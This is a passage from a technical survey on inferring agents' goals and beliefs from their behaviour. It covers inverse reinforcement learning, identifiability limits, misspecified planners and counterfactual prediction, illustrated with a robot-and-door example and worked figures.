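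Experimenters can control the payoff more tightly in a laboratory. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalyse experiments in which someone secretly picked one of two bingo cages at random and drew balls from it. The subjects knew the odds of each cage being picked and how many balls of each colour it held. They saw the drawn balls and, in some of the experiments, could earn a bonus by naming the right cage. The bonus was the same for both cages, so the design gave subjects no reason to favour either one. A subject who wants the bonus should name cage A exactly when they think it more likely than cage B.

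One choice reveals only whether a belief is above or below 50%. By varying the odds and the samples, the experimenters could see how much weight people gave to each. People chose the right cage more than 96% as often as a perfect Bayesian would. Some gave too much weight to the sample and others to the initial odds.

Mu and colleagues gave the same problems to several generations of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 did worse than people, and the later o1 was close to perfect. The models' written reasoning showed that GPT-3.5 often ignored the initial odds, while GPT-4 generally knew that Bayes' rule applied but made algebraic mistakes. An observer who saw only the choices could easily have taken those mistakes for a different way of weighing the evidence.

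Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model a person who controls a machine badly as acting sensibly on a wrong idea of how the machine responds. Their method uses tasks with known rewards to estimate the dynamics the person seems to believe in. It can then use this estimate to infer the person's goal from their actions in tasks where the goal is unknown.

They tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander with 12 participants. The software inferred what effect each player expected an action to have, then substituted the action that would really have that effect. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. When the method infers new goals, it assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same across tasks. If a player learns how the lander really responds, the old estimate of their beliefs will make their later actions suggest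 a different goal.

### Estimating goals and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, try to estimate everything at once. They distinguish three unknowns: the agent's reward, the dynamics it believes in and the true dynamics. The probability of a recorded trajectory is a product over its steps,

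Π π(a|s) P(s'|s,a),

times the probability of its starting state. The policy π depends on the reward and the believed dynamics, while P is the true transition function. Their algorithm adjusts the parameters of all three unknowns to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible.

Suppose an observer records 1,000 visits to the hall. The robot chooses a on 577 of them, and the door opens on 289 of those attempts. The outcomes show that the door really opens about half the time, but they can't be used to infer the robot's beliefs, which affect only its policy. The robot's choices depend on both x and its believed p, and every combination in the earlier table makes the 1,000 visits equally probable. The algorithm will find one of the best-fitting combinations, but which one depends on where it starts.

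Herman and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their experiment by assuming that the agent knows the true dynamics. The recorded transitions then provide evidence about the agent's beliefs, and its choices provide evidence about the dynamics. If the robot tried the door only four times, those four outcomes would be weak evidence of how reliable the door is. But if the observer knew roughly how much the robot valued each room, the robot's willingness to try the door would suggest that the door often works. Choices can therefore help estimate the effects of actions the agent rarely or never took.

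The simulated agent in the experiment moves across a satellite image divided into a grid. On open ground, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise veers left or right. In forest, only 30% of moves succeed, so the agent must choose between short cuts through the trees and longer, more reliable routes. The reward has two unknown weights, one for image brightness, which favours roads, and one for reaching the goal. The transition model has 45 parameters.

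Herman and colleagues compared their joint estimation method with two others that estimated the dynamics from the recorded transitions alone. Their method gave more accurate dynamics and a policy closer to the agent's, especially with few demonstrations. It also predicted the agent's behaviour better on a second satellite image.

These results show that joint estimation uses limited data more efficiently when the agent's beliefs are correct. The experiment does not test whether the method can separate a false belief from an unusual goal. The accompanying theorems prove that, for a given set of parameters, the soft Q-values and their gradients are unique and repeated updates converge to them. This doesn't rule out other parameters that fit equally well. Restricting the reward to two weights also removes much of the ambiguity, since most shaping terms are not a combination of brightness and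 reaching the goal.

### Choices between partial trajectories

Asking a person to pick the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour can separate goals from beliefs without assuming that the beliefs are correct. AI developers often use such comparisons to learn what people want, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study them in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. The clips show outcomes as well as actions, so the person can react to what happened and not only to what they expected to happen.

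Developers usually assume that people compare the rewards collected within each clip. But a chess player who sees two short stretches of a game will probably prefer the one in which the opponent loses a queen, because it makes a win more likely. A system that counted only rewards within the clip would learn that the player wants to capture queens. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its bootstrapped return,

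Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T),

where the sum runs over the steps of the clip and V(s_T) is how much reward the person expects after its final state s_T. The value function V contains the person's beliefs about the future, right or wrong.

Suppose a person values the robot's visit to the kitchen at x = 2 and its visit to the charger at y = 1. One clip shows the robot going from the hall to the kitchen and back, and another shows it going from the hall to the charger and back. Both end in the hall, so V(H) cancels and the scores differ by x − y = 1. If the person's choices follow the softmax rule with λ = 1, they pick the kitchen clip 73.1% of the time, whatever they think about the door, because it has already opened in that clip. As with the wife's bets on the placebo, the uncertain fact is taken as settled. Comparing clips with different endings can then show how the person values each ending.

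Comparisons between clips that start in different states rule out potential shaping. In a deterministic environment, adding Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at each step and subtracting Φ from the value function lowers every clip's score by Φ at its first state. This affects the choices when the clips start in different states, but not when they all start in the same state.

Marklund and Van Roy assume as axioms that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over infinitely long futures, and that the person imagines each clip continuing under some fixed policy and transition function and prefers the clip with the better imagined future. They also require that the starting state not affect how much time the agent spends in each state in the long run. They prove that some pair of a reward and a value function then explains all the person's choices between clips. In every such pair,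 the reward correctly ranks infinite futures, even if the imagined policy and transition function are completely wrong.

They illustrate this with two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believes that the robot can leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one, and so places a high value on the other corners. The two therefore choose differently between many clips. The learning algorithm recovered almost the same reward function from each person's choices alone. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal has a reward of 1 and every other square has 0.

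This test excluded pairs of clips that ended in the same square, which made learning harder. When the researchers multiplied one person's value function by factors of up to eight, learning slowed considerably, because the expected future increasingly outweighed the rewards in the clips. Showing only pairs that ended in the same square sped it up again.

The method recovers the value the person expects from each state, but usually not their full beliefs about the dynamics, because many transition functions are compatible with the same value function. The person must also see everything in the clip that matters to them, and watching it must not change their beliefs. For example, the second person might learn that the grid does not wrap around by watching the robot hit a wall and stay there. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such learning as an extension.

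The separation also depends on how people compare clips. They might judge how good each action was compared with the best one available, instead of adding up the rewards in the clip and those they expect afterwards. Under this rule, someone who believes that the robot can pass through walls will give a high score to a move into the left wall. A person who adds up rewards, finds that move rewarding in itself and expects nothing afterwards would make exactly the same choices. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped returns will infer the second person's reward, and a robot trained on it will walk into the wall.

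## When the agent's way of choosing is unknown

An observer who knows exactly what an agent believes still needs to know how it chooses in order to infer its goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110. But thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, they sometimes take the $100. They might value having money today for its own sake, or they might want as much money as possible and give in to temptation.

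A planner maps a goal and a world model to a policy. It covers everything about how the agent chooses, including its foresight, impatience, noise and faulty arithmetic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who knows the environment and the policy π exactly can split the policy into a planner p and a goal, expressed as a reward R. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They argue that many very different pairs are compatible, and that choosing the simplest pair will not lead to the right one.

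### Every goal fits some planner

Suppose the door works half the time and the robot has one of two goals. R gives 2 for arriving at the kitchen and 1 for arriving at the charger, and −R gives −2 and −1. Always choosing a is then the best policy under R and the worst under −R. With two goals and two possible choices in the hall, there are four planners:

| Planner | Choice if the goal is R | Choice if the goal is −R |
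|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | a | b |
| Minimiser | b | a |
| Always a | a | a |
| Always b | b | b |

A robot that always chooses a could be a maximiser with goal R, a minimiser with goal −R, or a robot that chooses a whatever its goal is. A fourth possible planner never chooses a. Each goal explains the choice under two of the four planners, so an observer who considers all four equally likely learns nothing about the goal. If the observer instead gives the maximiser a probability of 90%, the minimiser 2% and the other two 4% each, and starts from even odds on the two goals, seeing the robot choose a raises the probability of R to 94%. That figure depends on the prior over planners, and watching the robot for longer will not show whether the prior was reasonable.

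Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. A policy's regret is how far its value falls short of the best policy's value. If the goal is −R instead of R, the best and worst policies swap places. A policy's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst values, so at least one of them is at least half that gap. For the robot, the values under R run from 5.26 to 6.90, so any policy has a regret of at least 0.82 under one of the two goals. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a general version of this result from Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy a helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half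 the largest regret possible under any reward.

Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because the theorem also covers any collection of environments. We can treat the collection as one large environment whose state includes which building the robot is in. Amin and Singh's experimenter could remove every ambiguity except the reward's scale and level, but only by knowing that the agent maximises reward. In the series of doors that revealed x/y = 3, a minimiser with rewards of −3 and −1 would have made the same choice at every door.

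### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Results like this one usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations. A planner that ignores its goal and stores an action for every state seems more complicated than one that maximises. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

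| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | It chooses a and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, otherwise 0 | It wants to choose a |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, otherwise 0 | It hates choosing a and does it anyway |

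The shortest program for any compatible pair can be extended to produce any of the three degenerate pairs. Applying the pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into the degenerate pair. If these additions take c bits, no degenerate pair is more than c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. The size of c depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that represents the true pair by a single symbol, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit the claim to languages in which the additions are short.

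The same reasoning applies to the opposite goal. Changing two signs turns a program for a planner and its reward into a program for the opposite planner and reward. A maximiser with goal R and a minimiser with goal −R are therefore about equally simple.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not change much, because a planner that does not use its reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to the other two degenerate pairs by letting the planner read the reward function's source code.

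### Is the true pair more complex?

A preference for simplicity favours a degenerate pair only if the true pair is clearly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they support this only with three informal arguments.

They first argue that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that treats this effect as a bias has to specify the size of the bias in each case. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In the first two, for example, the agent never makes a mistake.

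They also argue that the policy does not settle what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people's judgements about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour, but they have not found one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, has replied that these arguments make the wrong comparison. The true pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour, which is also very complex. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both parts of the pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. Even a small difference could matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's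 probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

Kokotajlo also argues that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this split has degenerate versions too, such as a "law" that lists everything that happens. Most people still rely on simplicity to identify the right laws.

Armstrong answered that a physicist with complete data and unlimited computing power could predict everything, but an observer who could predict everything a person does would still have to decide which part of the explanation is the goal. This answer is incomplete, since physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't learn from a list of actual events. His answer about complexity is better. The true pair determines the size of every mistake as well as the policy, so it can be as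 short as the shortest program for the policy only if the mistakes follow from the policy in some simple way, and nobody has found such a way. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee initially called a similar assumption unjustified but found the authors' explanation convincing.

Kokotajlo's objection shows that the conjecture is unproven, and whether it is true may depend on how brains work. But even if he is right about the three degenerate pairs, the pair made up of a minimiser and the opposite goal is still about as simple as the true pair. Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity is not enough. A good theory of the brain might have many components, and deciding which of them count as goals could be a philosophical question.

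### Assumptions that behaviour cannot justify

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the goal or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption is that paying more for better chocolate reflects a preference, while paying more because of a social security number is a mistake. Because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

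Asking people what they want can reveal their goal only if we make further assumptions, because speech is also behaviour. Someone who says "I'd be exercising now if I were more rational" seems to describe both their goal and their planner, but some planners would make a person say this whatever their goal was. Taking the statement as honest and well informed is a normative assumption, though often a reasonable one.

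Another suggestion is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The first explanation would be much more plausible if we could read her decision procedure and found that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high. But we would have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and the chance of winning, and identifying those parts in a human brain is difficult.

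This ambiguity does not affect predictions of what the agent will do in situations that its known policy covers, since all compatible pairs give the same predictions there. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences. It points out that the simplest account of someone's behaviour may be a poor guide to what would satisfy them.

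### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a planner from examples instead of relying on a fixed model of human error. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone would not rule out an agent that minimises the opposite reward, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. Under the second assumption, the network learns to imitate an optimal planner before it learns from the data.

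The agents were simulated and moved around small grids. Some were optimal, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
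| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimality | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last method illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point. It predicted 72.4% of optimal agents' moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimality, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

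When the agent really was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered a reward that earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the learned planners reached about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. Better networks could reduce that loss, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption shared by all methods of learning a planner.

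*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the investigator choose which parts of the explanation to fix and infer the others from behaviour. In its simulated clinic, a doctor can order tests that are 70% accurate or make a diagnosis. Each test costs 1, a correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one costs 36. Half the patients are ill, so the probability of illness is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for the third positive test, but two biased doctors diagnose the illness after the second, one because she overestimates how informative the tests are and the other because she requires less evidence, though she interprets the tests correctly.

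Standard inverse reinforcement learning attributes both biases to the doctors' goals. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.60 times the reward for a correct one, but the method infers a ratio of 2.70 for the first doctor and 2.60 for the second. These estimates are too close to tell the two doctors apart. Jarrett and colleagues could distinguish the two biases when they fixed the reward at its true value.

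Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They fixed the costs and benefits of ordering a brain scan and inferred how optimistic the clinicians' beliefs seemed to be. The clinicians appeared less optimistic with patients over 75 and with those who had a genetic risk factor. But if the clinicians considered scans more valuable for these patients, the inferred difference in optimism would actually have been a difference in goals. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters are "as-if" descriptions of behaviour, not claims about what happens in a clinician's head.

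A bias that the observer knows about can make the goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its move does not reveal which reward is larger. An optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so an observer who knows that the agent is optimistic can tell which reward that is.

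### When the assumed planner is roughly right

In practice, an observer usually has some idea of how the agent chooses but gets the details wrong. Skalse and Abate study which of these mistakes are harmless. Let g(R) be the policy that an agent with reward R actually follows, and f(R) the policy that the observer expects from it. The observer sees g(R) and infers some reward R' for which f(R') = g(R).

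What makes R' good enough depends on its use. We might need R' to rank all policies in the same way as R, or only to have the same optimal policies. Call two rewards equivalent if they agree in whichever respect we need. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if the following conditions hold:

- Every reward that the observer could infer is equivalent to the true one.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
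- If f were correct, the observer would always infer an equivalent reward.
- f and g are different.

They prove the following theorem. Suppose the third condition holds. Then f is robust to g if and only if f and g are different and

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some function that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the agent must behave exactly as the observer would expect from an agent with an equivalent reward.

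To prove this, first suppose that such a t exists and the observer infers R' from g(R). Then f(R') = f(t(R)), so by the third condition R' is equivalent to t(R), which is equivalent to R. For the other direction, suppose f is robust to g. By the second condition, every policy g(R) equals f(R') for some R'. Let t(R) be one such R'. By the first condition, t(R) is equivalent to R.

Suppose the observer assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with temperature λ, and needs the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly in the same environment. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Only the multiplication affects a Boltzmann-rational policy, and it has the same effect as changing the temperature. The observer can therefore be wrong about the temperature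 and still rank policies correctly, but any other error in f will produce a wrong ranking for some rewards.

Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless only if the observer leaves the scale of the reward open. Take the robot with λ = 1, p = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 1. An observer who assumes λ = 2 and leaves the scale open will infer rewards that are twice as large, which still rank policies correctly. But if the observer knows that y = 1 and holds it fixed, the same mistake will lead them to infer x = 2.47. They will then predict that the robot chooses action a 67.6% of the time after a repair, when the true rate is 73.1%.

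The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many more errors if the observer needs only the optimal policies. Under this model, the most frequent action in each state is the best one. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes, takes the best action most often, and takes actions that tie for best equally often. The inferred optimal policy is the same whether the robot takes the better action 51% or 99% of the time.

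A systematic bias can break this rule. With p = 0.5, x = 1.8 and y = 1, action a is better for a robot with γ = 0.9, but a noisy robot that looks only one step ahead will choose b more often. The observer will conclude that going to the charger is the best policy.

Assuming that the agent takes all the best actions and no others rules out mistakes. Equivalent rewards then all produce the same policy, so f(t(R)) is always f(R) and no g other than f can satisfy the theorem. Under this assumption, an agent that takes every action at least some of the time would seem to consider all actions equally good. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, rewards inferred from a Boltzmann-rational agent earned 90.7% of the maximum when the observer's model was correct, but only 8.5% when the observer assumed that the agent was optimal.

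### A wrong discount factor or transition function

Even a small error in the discount factor can change which policy seems best. Suppose the robot gets an average reward of 1.5 for choosing a and 91 for choosing b, and loses 100 when it leaves the charger. At γ = 0.9, the discounted loss cancels 90 of the 91, so "always b" is worth 5.26 and "always a" is worth 10.34. If the robot is Boltzmann-rational with λ = 1, it chooses a on 72.4% of its visits to the hall.

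An observer knows all of this except the reward for b, but believes the discount factor γ is 0.91. The payment then seems to cancel 91, so the observer needs a reward of 92 for b to explain the robot's choices. If someone later plans for the robot with this reward and the correct γ, "always b" will seem worth 10.55, slightly more than "always a". The robot will go to the charger every time and lose about half the value it could have had.

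An error in the transition function has a similar effect. If b leads to the charger only 99% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall, an observer who believes it always leads there will overestimate how often the robot is penalized. The inferred reward for b will be too high by about 0.9.

These errors are large because the big reward for b and the big penalty for reaching the charger nearly cancel, as in potential shaping. Like the shaped reward earlier, they cancel at only one discount factor. Here the cancellation also depends on the transition function, because the robot earns the reward for b wherever b leads but incurs the penalty only if it reaches the charger. The error grows with the size of the two terms. Skalse and Abate find that even small errors in the discount factor or the transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure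 these errors after removing differences in shaping and scale, so a large error means that using the inferred reward to choose a policy can lead to a much worse one. This is a worst case, and an observer who knows that the rewards and penalties are small can expect smaller errors.

The observer cannot detect any of these mistakes from the observed policy alone. If a policy takes every action with positive probability in every state, some reward would make a Boltzmann-rational agent follow it, whatever temperature, discount factor and transition function the observer assumes.

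## Predicting behaviour in a new environment without full identification

Even when the observer is right about how the agent chooses, many goals or world models usually fit its behaviour. But the observer may only want to know what the agent will do after one particular change. If every goal or model that fits leads to the same prediction, the observer doesn't need to know which one is true. If the predictions differ, the observer can report their range.

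Economists call a prediction of behaviour in a changed environment a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calls a counterfactual identified if all models that fit the data predict the same response to the change. In its setting, the observer knows the transition function and the discount factor but not the reward.

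### Changes that every candidate reward predicts alike

With λ = 1, p = 0.5 and an average reward of 1 for either action in the hall, the soft-optimal robot chooses a on 56.7% of its visits. The log-policy reward, −0.57 for a and −0.84 for b, fits this behaviour equally well. Adding a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the reward for b lowers the robot's rate of choosing a to 45.9% under both rewards, and under every other compatible reward.

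Suppose instead that someone raises the reward for b by 50%. The true reward for b goes from 1 to 1.5, so the rate of a again falls to 45.9%. But under the log-policy reward, b goes from −0.84 to −1.26. This makes b look worse, so the predicted rate of a rises to 65.6%.

Economists face this problem when they study subsidies that cover a percentage of firms' entry costs. To estimate those costs, they often assume that a firm gets nothing for its assets when it leaves the market. In a simulation, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this assumption can make the estimated entry costs too low or even negative, which can give the subsidy's predicted effect the wrong sign.

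They also give a general test. Let r_a be the list of rewards for action a, with one entry per state, and choose any action J as a reference. As with an anchor action, fixing r_J determines the other rewards:

r_a = A_a r_J + c_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

The observer can calculate A_a from the transition probabilities, and c_a from these and the policy. After the change, an equation of the same form holds with a new matrix Ã_a, and the new c_a determine the new policy. Suppose the change multiplies each r_a by a matrix H_a and perhaps adds a known amount. The unknown r_J then drops out of the prediction exactly when

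H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every action a.

A fixed bonus passes this test because it doesn't change the transitions and every H_a is the identity matrix. Raising the reward for b alone by 50% fails because H_a then differs between the two actions. A change in the transition probabilities passes only if it leaves A_a unchanged. For an agent with γ = 0, A_a is always the identity matrix, so changing the transitions can't cause a failure.

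Published studies often change the transitions anyway, for example by making demand more volatile. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most of the resulting predictions are identified if the reward has the parametric form the study assumes, so the predictions depend on that form being correct.

Taking an option away also has an identified effect on behaviour, though further conditions apply if some states disappear with it. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the observer can also use the log-policy reward to work out how much the agent loses. Suppose someone blocks action a, so that the robot must always choose b in the hall:

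| | Value of current policy | Value without a | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 6.080 | 5.263 | 0.817 |
| Log-policy reward | −6.876 | −7.693 | 0.817 |

The losses agree because potential shaping shifts both values by 12.956. Van der Laan and colleagues construct estimators for such differences in value, with valid confidence intervals and errors that shrink as one over the square root of the number of observed trajectories. They warn that if the transitions or the discount factor change, the differences generally depend on which reward is true.

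Rewards that predict the same behaviour can predict different levels of welfare. If someone doubles all the robot's rewards, every compatible reward predicts the same new policy. But doubling a reward also doubles its shaping term, so the predicted gain in the robot's welfare depends on which compatible reward is used.

A wrong assumption can be harmless for one prediction but not for another. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. The original study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero in order to identify the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected that assumption, using farmland resale prices as evidence of how much owners valued their land. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. Their predictions differed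 for an increase in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause, and sometimes even had opposite signs.

### Reporting a range

When the candidates disagree, even rough knowledge of the reward may limit how much they disagree. With b as the anchor, the predicted rate of choosing a after a repair was 61.6% if b gives no reward in the hall and 73.1% if it gives 1. An observer who knows only that this reward is between 0 and 1 can predict a rate between those two figures. Knowing that the reward is at least 0.5 raises the lower bound to 67.6%.

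*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for outcomes such as average welfare. The user can add mild restrictions that gradually narrow the range of possible values. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2020) shows that these values form an interval when the outcome is a single number.

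### An agent with a known goal and unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask the same question about an agent whose goal is known. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility Y between 0 and 1, according to its own causal model of the world. The observer sees what happens after each possible decision in the training environment, including the utility, but not the agent's model.

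They assume the agent is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the probabilities of all observed variables after every decision in training. This is plausible for a competent agent with enough training experience. But a grounded agent may still hold any belief about what would happen if something other than its decision changed.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure Z, which is either 0 or 1. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1. The table shows two models the AI might have. Both have five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart. Each cell from the third column on shows whether a patient recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1.

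| Type | Z in training | In training, both models | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, and about types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing. They differ on the other three types, whose blood pressure is never 1 in training. The AI will choose treatment 1 with model 1 and treatment 0 with model 2.

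Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is suboptimal under every model that fits. The agent is strongly predictable if one decision is best under all of these models. When there are only two possible decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

Their first theorem says when the observer can rule out a decision d* after an intervention that sets Z to a value z. For each decision d, let q_d be the proportion of training cases in which Z already equals z and the agent sees a given context c, such as the patient's age. Let m_d be the average utility in those cases, and let u_d be the proportion of cases in which Z has some other value. The agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if, for some d* and some alternative d,

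m_d q_d / (q_d + u_d) − (m_d* q_d* + u_d*) / (q_d* + u_d*) > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility the agent could assign to d. The intervention does not affect cases in which Z already equals z, so these contribute a known total of m_d q_d. The agent could believe anything about the other cases. At worst, they all end up in context c with utility 0, which adds u_d to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. The second fraction is the highest expected utility the agent could assign to d*, with all the unknown cases ending up in context c with utility 1. If the first fraction is larger than the second, the agent will not choose d*. Strong predictability requires the lowest possible expected utility of one decision to be larger than the highest possible expected utility of every other.

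The medical AI sees no context, so both denominators are 1. In training, 40% of patients have Z = 1. All of them recover with treatment 1 and half of them with treatment 0, which gives these limits:

| | Lowest possible recovery rate | Highest possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The AI's preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is the recovery rate it expects with treatment 1 minus the rate it expects with treatment 0. This gap could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Since both bounds are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

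Observing more patients would not have helped. If a proportion P of patients have Z = 1 in training, the observer can make a prediction only if these patients' recovery rates differ between the treatments by more than (1 − P)/P. That threshold is about 11 percentage points at P = 0.9, but 150 points at P = 0.4, which no difference can exceed. Without a context, the observer can therefore rule out a decision on this basis only if the new condition already held in most training cases.

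### Assumptions that narrow or widen the bounds

An agent grounded in several environments is more predictable, because the observer can use the tightest bound from any of them. In the extreme case, where the AI has also learned from a trial in which everyone took the second drug, the observer can predict its behaviour exactly.

Knowledge about causes also helps. If no hidden factor influenced both blood pressure and recovery, patients with Z = 1 in training would be representative of everyone who takes the drug. An AI that knew this would expect recovery rates of 100% with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0, and would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten under the weaker assumption that no such factor remains once an observed third variable is taken into account.

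The bounds also depend on what the agent and the observer know about the change. If they know only that something has changed how blood pressure arises, the preference gap could be as low as −1 for either treatment, whatever the training data. Data on the new population help somewhat. If 90% of the new patients have Z = 1, Bellot and colleagues obtain lower bounds of −0.55 and −1 for the two treatments in patients with Z = 1.

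Prediction is harder when we assume less about the agent. If its beliefs about the training environment can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. The agent might also pursue a proxy for recovery. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases in which the patient recovers, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds are −1.

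These bounds cover every causal model that fits, however contrived. A real AI may be much more likely to have some of these models than others, but the theorems don't take this into account. They also assume unlimited data and a world without feedback loops.

### Perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour shows how fair or harmful an agent believes its decisions to be. They define fairness by comparing how well people in one group do, on average, with how well the same people would have done if they had belonged to another group. The agent believes its decisions are fair if its model implies that this difference is zero.

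The observer cannot answer this question from observations. If people in the first group have an average utility of 0.7, the agent may believe that being in the other group would have lowered this to 0 or raised it to 1, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is close to fair.

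The paper's introduction makes the same claim about harm, but its results on harm are less negative. A decision harms someone if they would have done well under a default decision and do badly under this one. Suppose 70% of patients recover with the default treatment and 50% with the AI's choice. Then at least 20% must recover only with the default, and at most 50% can, since the other half recover with the AI's choice. A grounded AI's beliefs about harm must lie in this range. (The formula printed in the paper's theorem appears to contain a slip. It implies that replacing one treatment that always works with another would harm every patient.)

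### Choosing a policy when the candidates disagree

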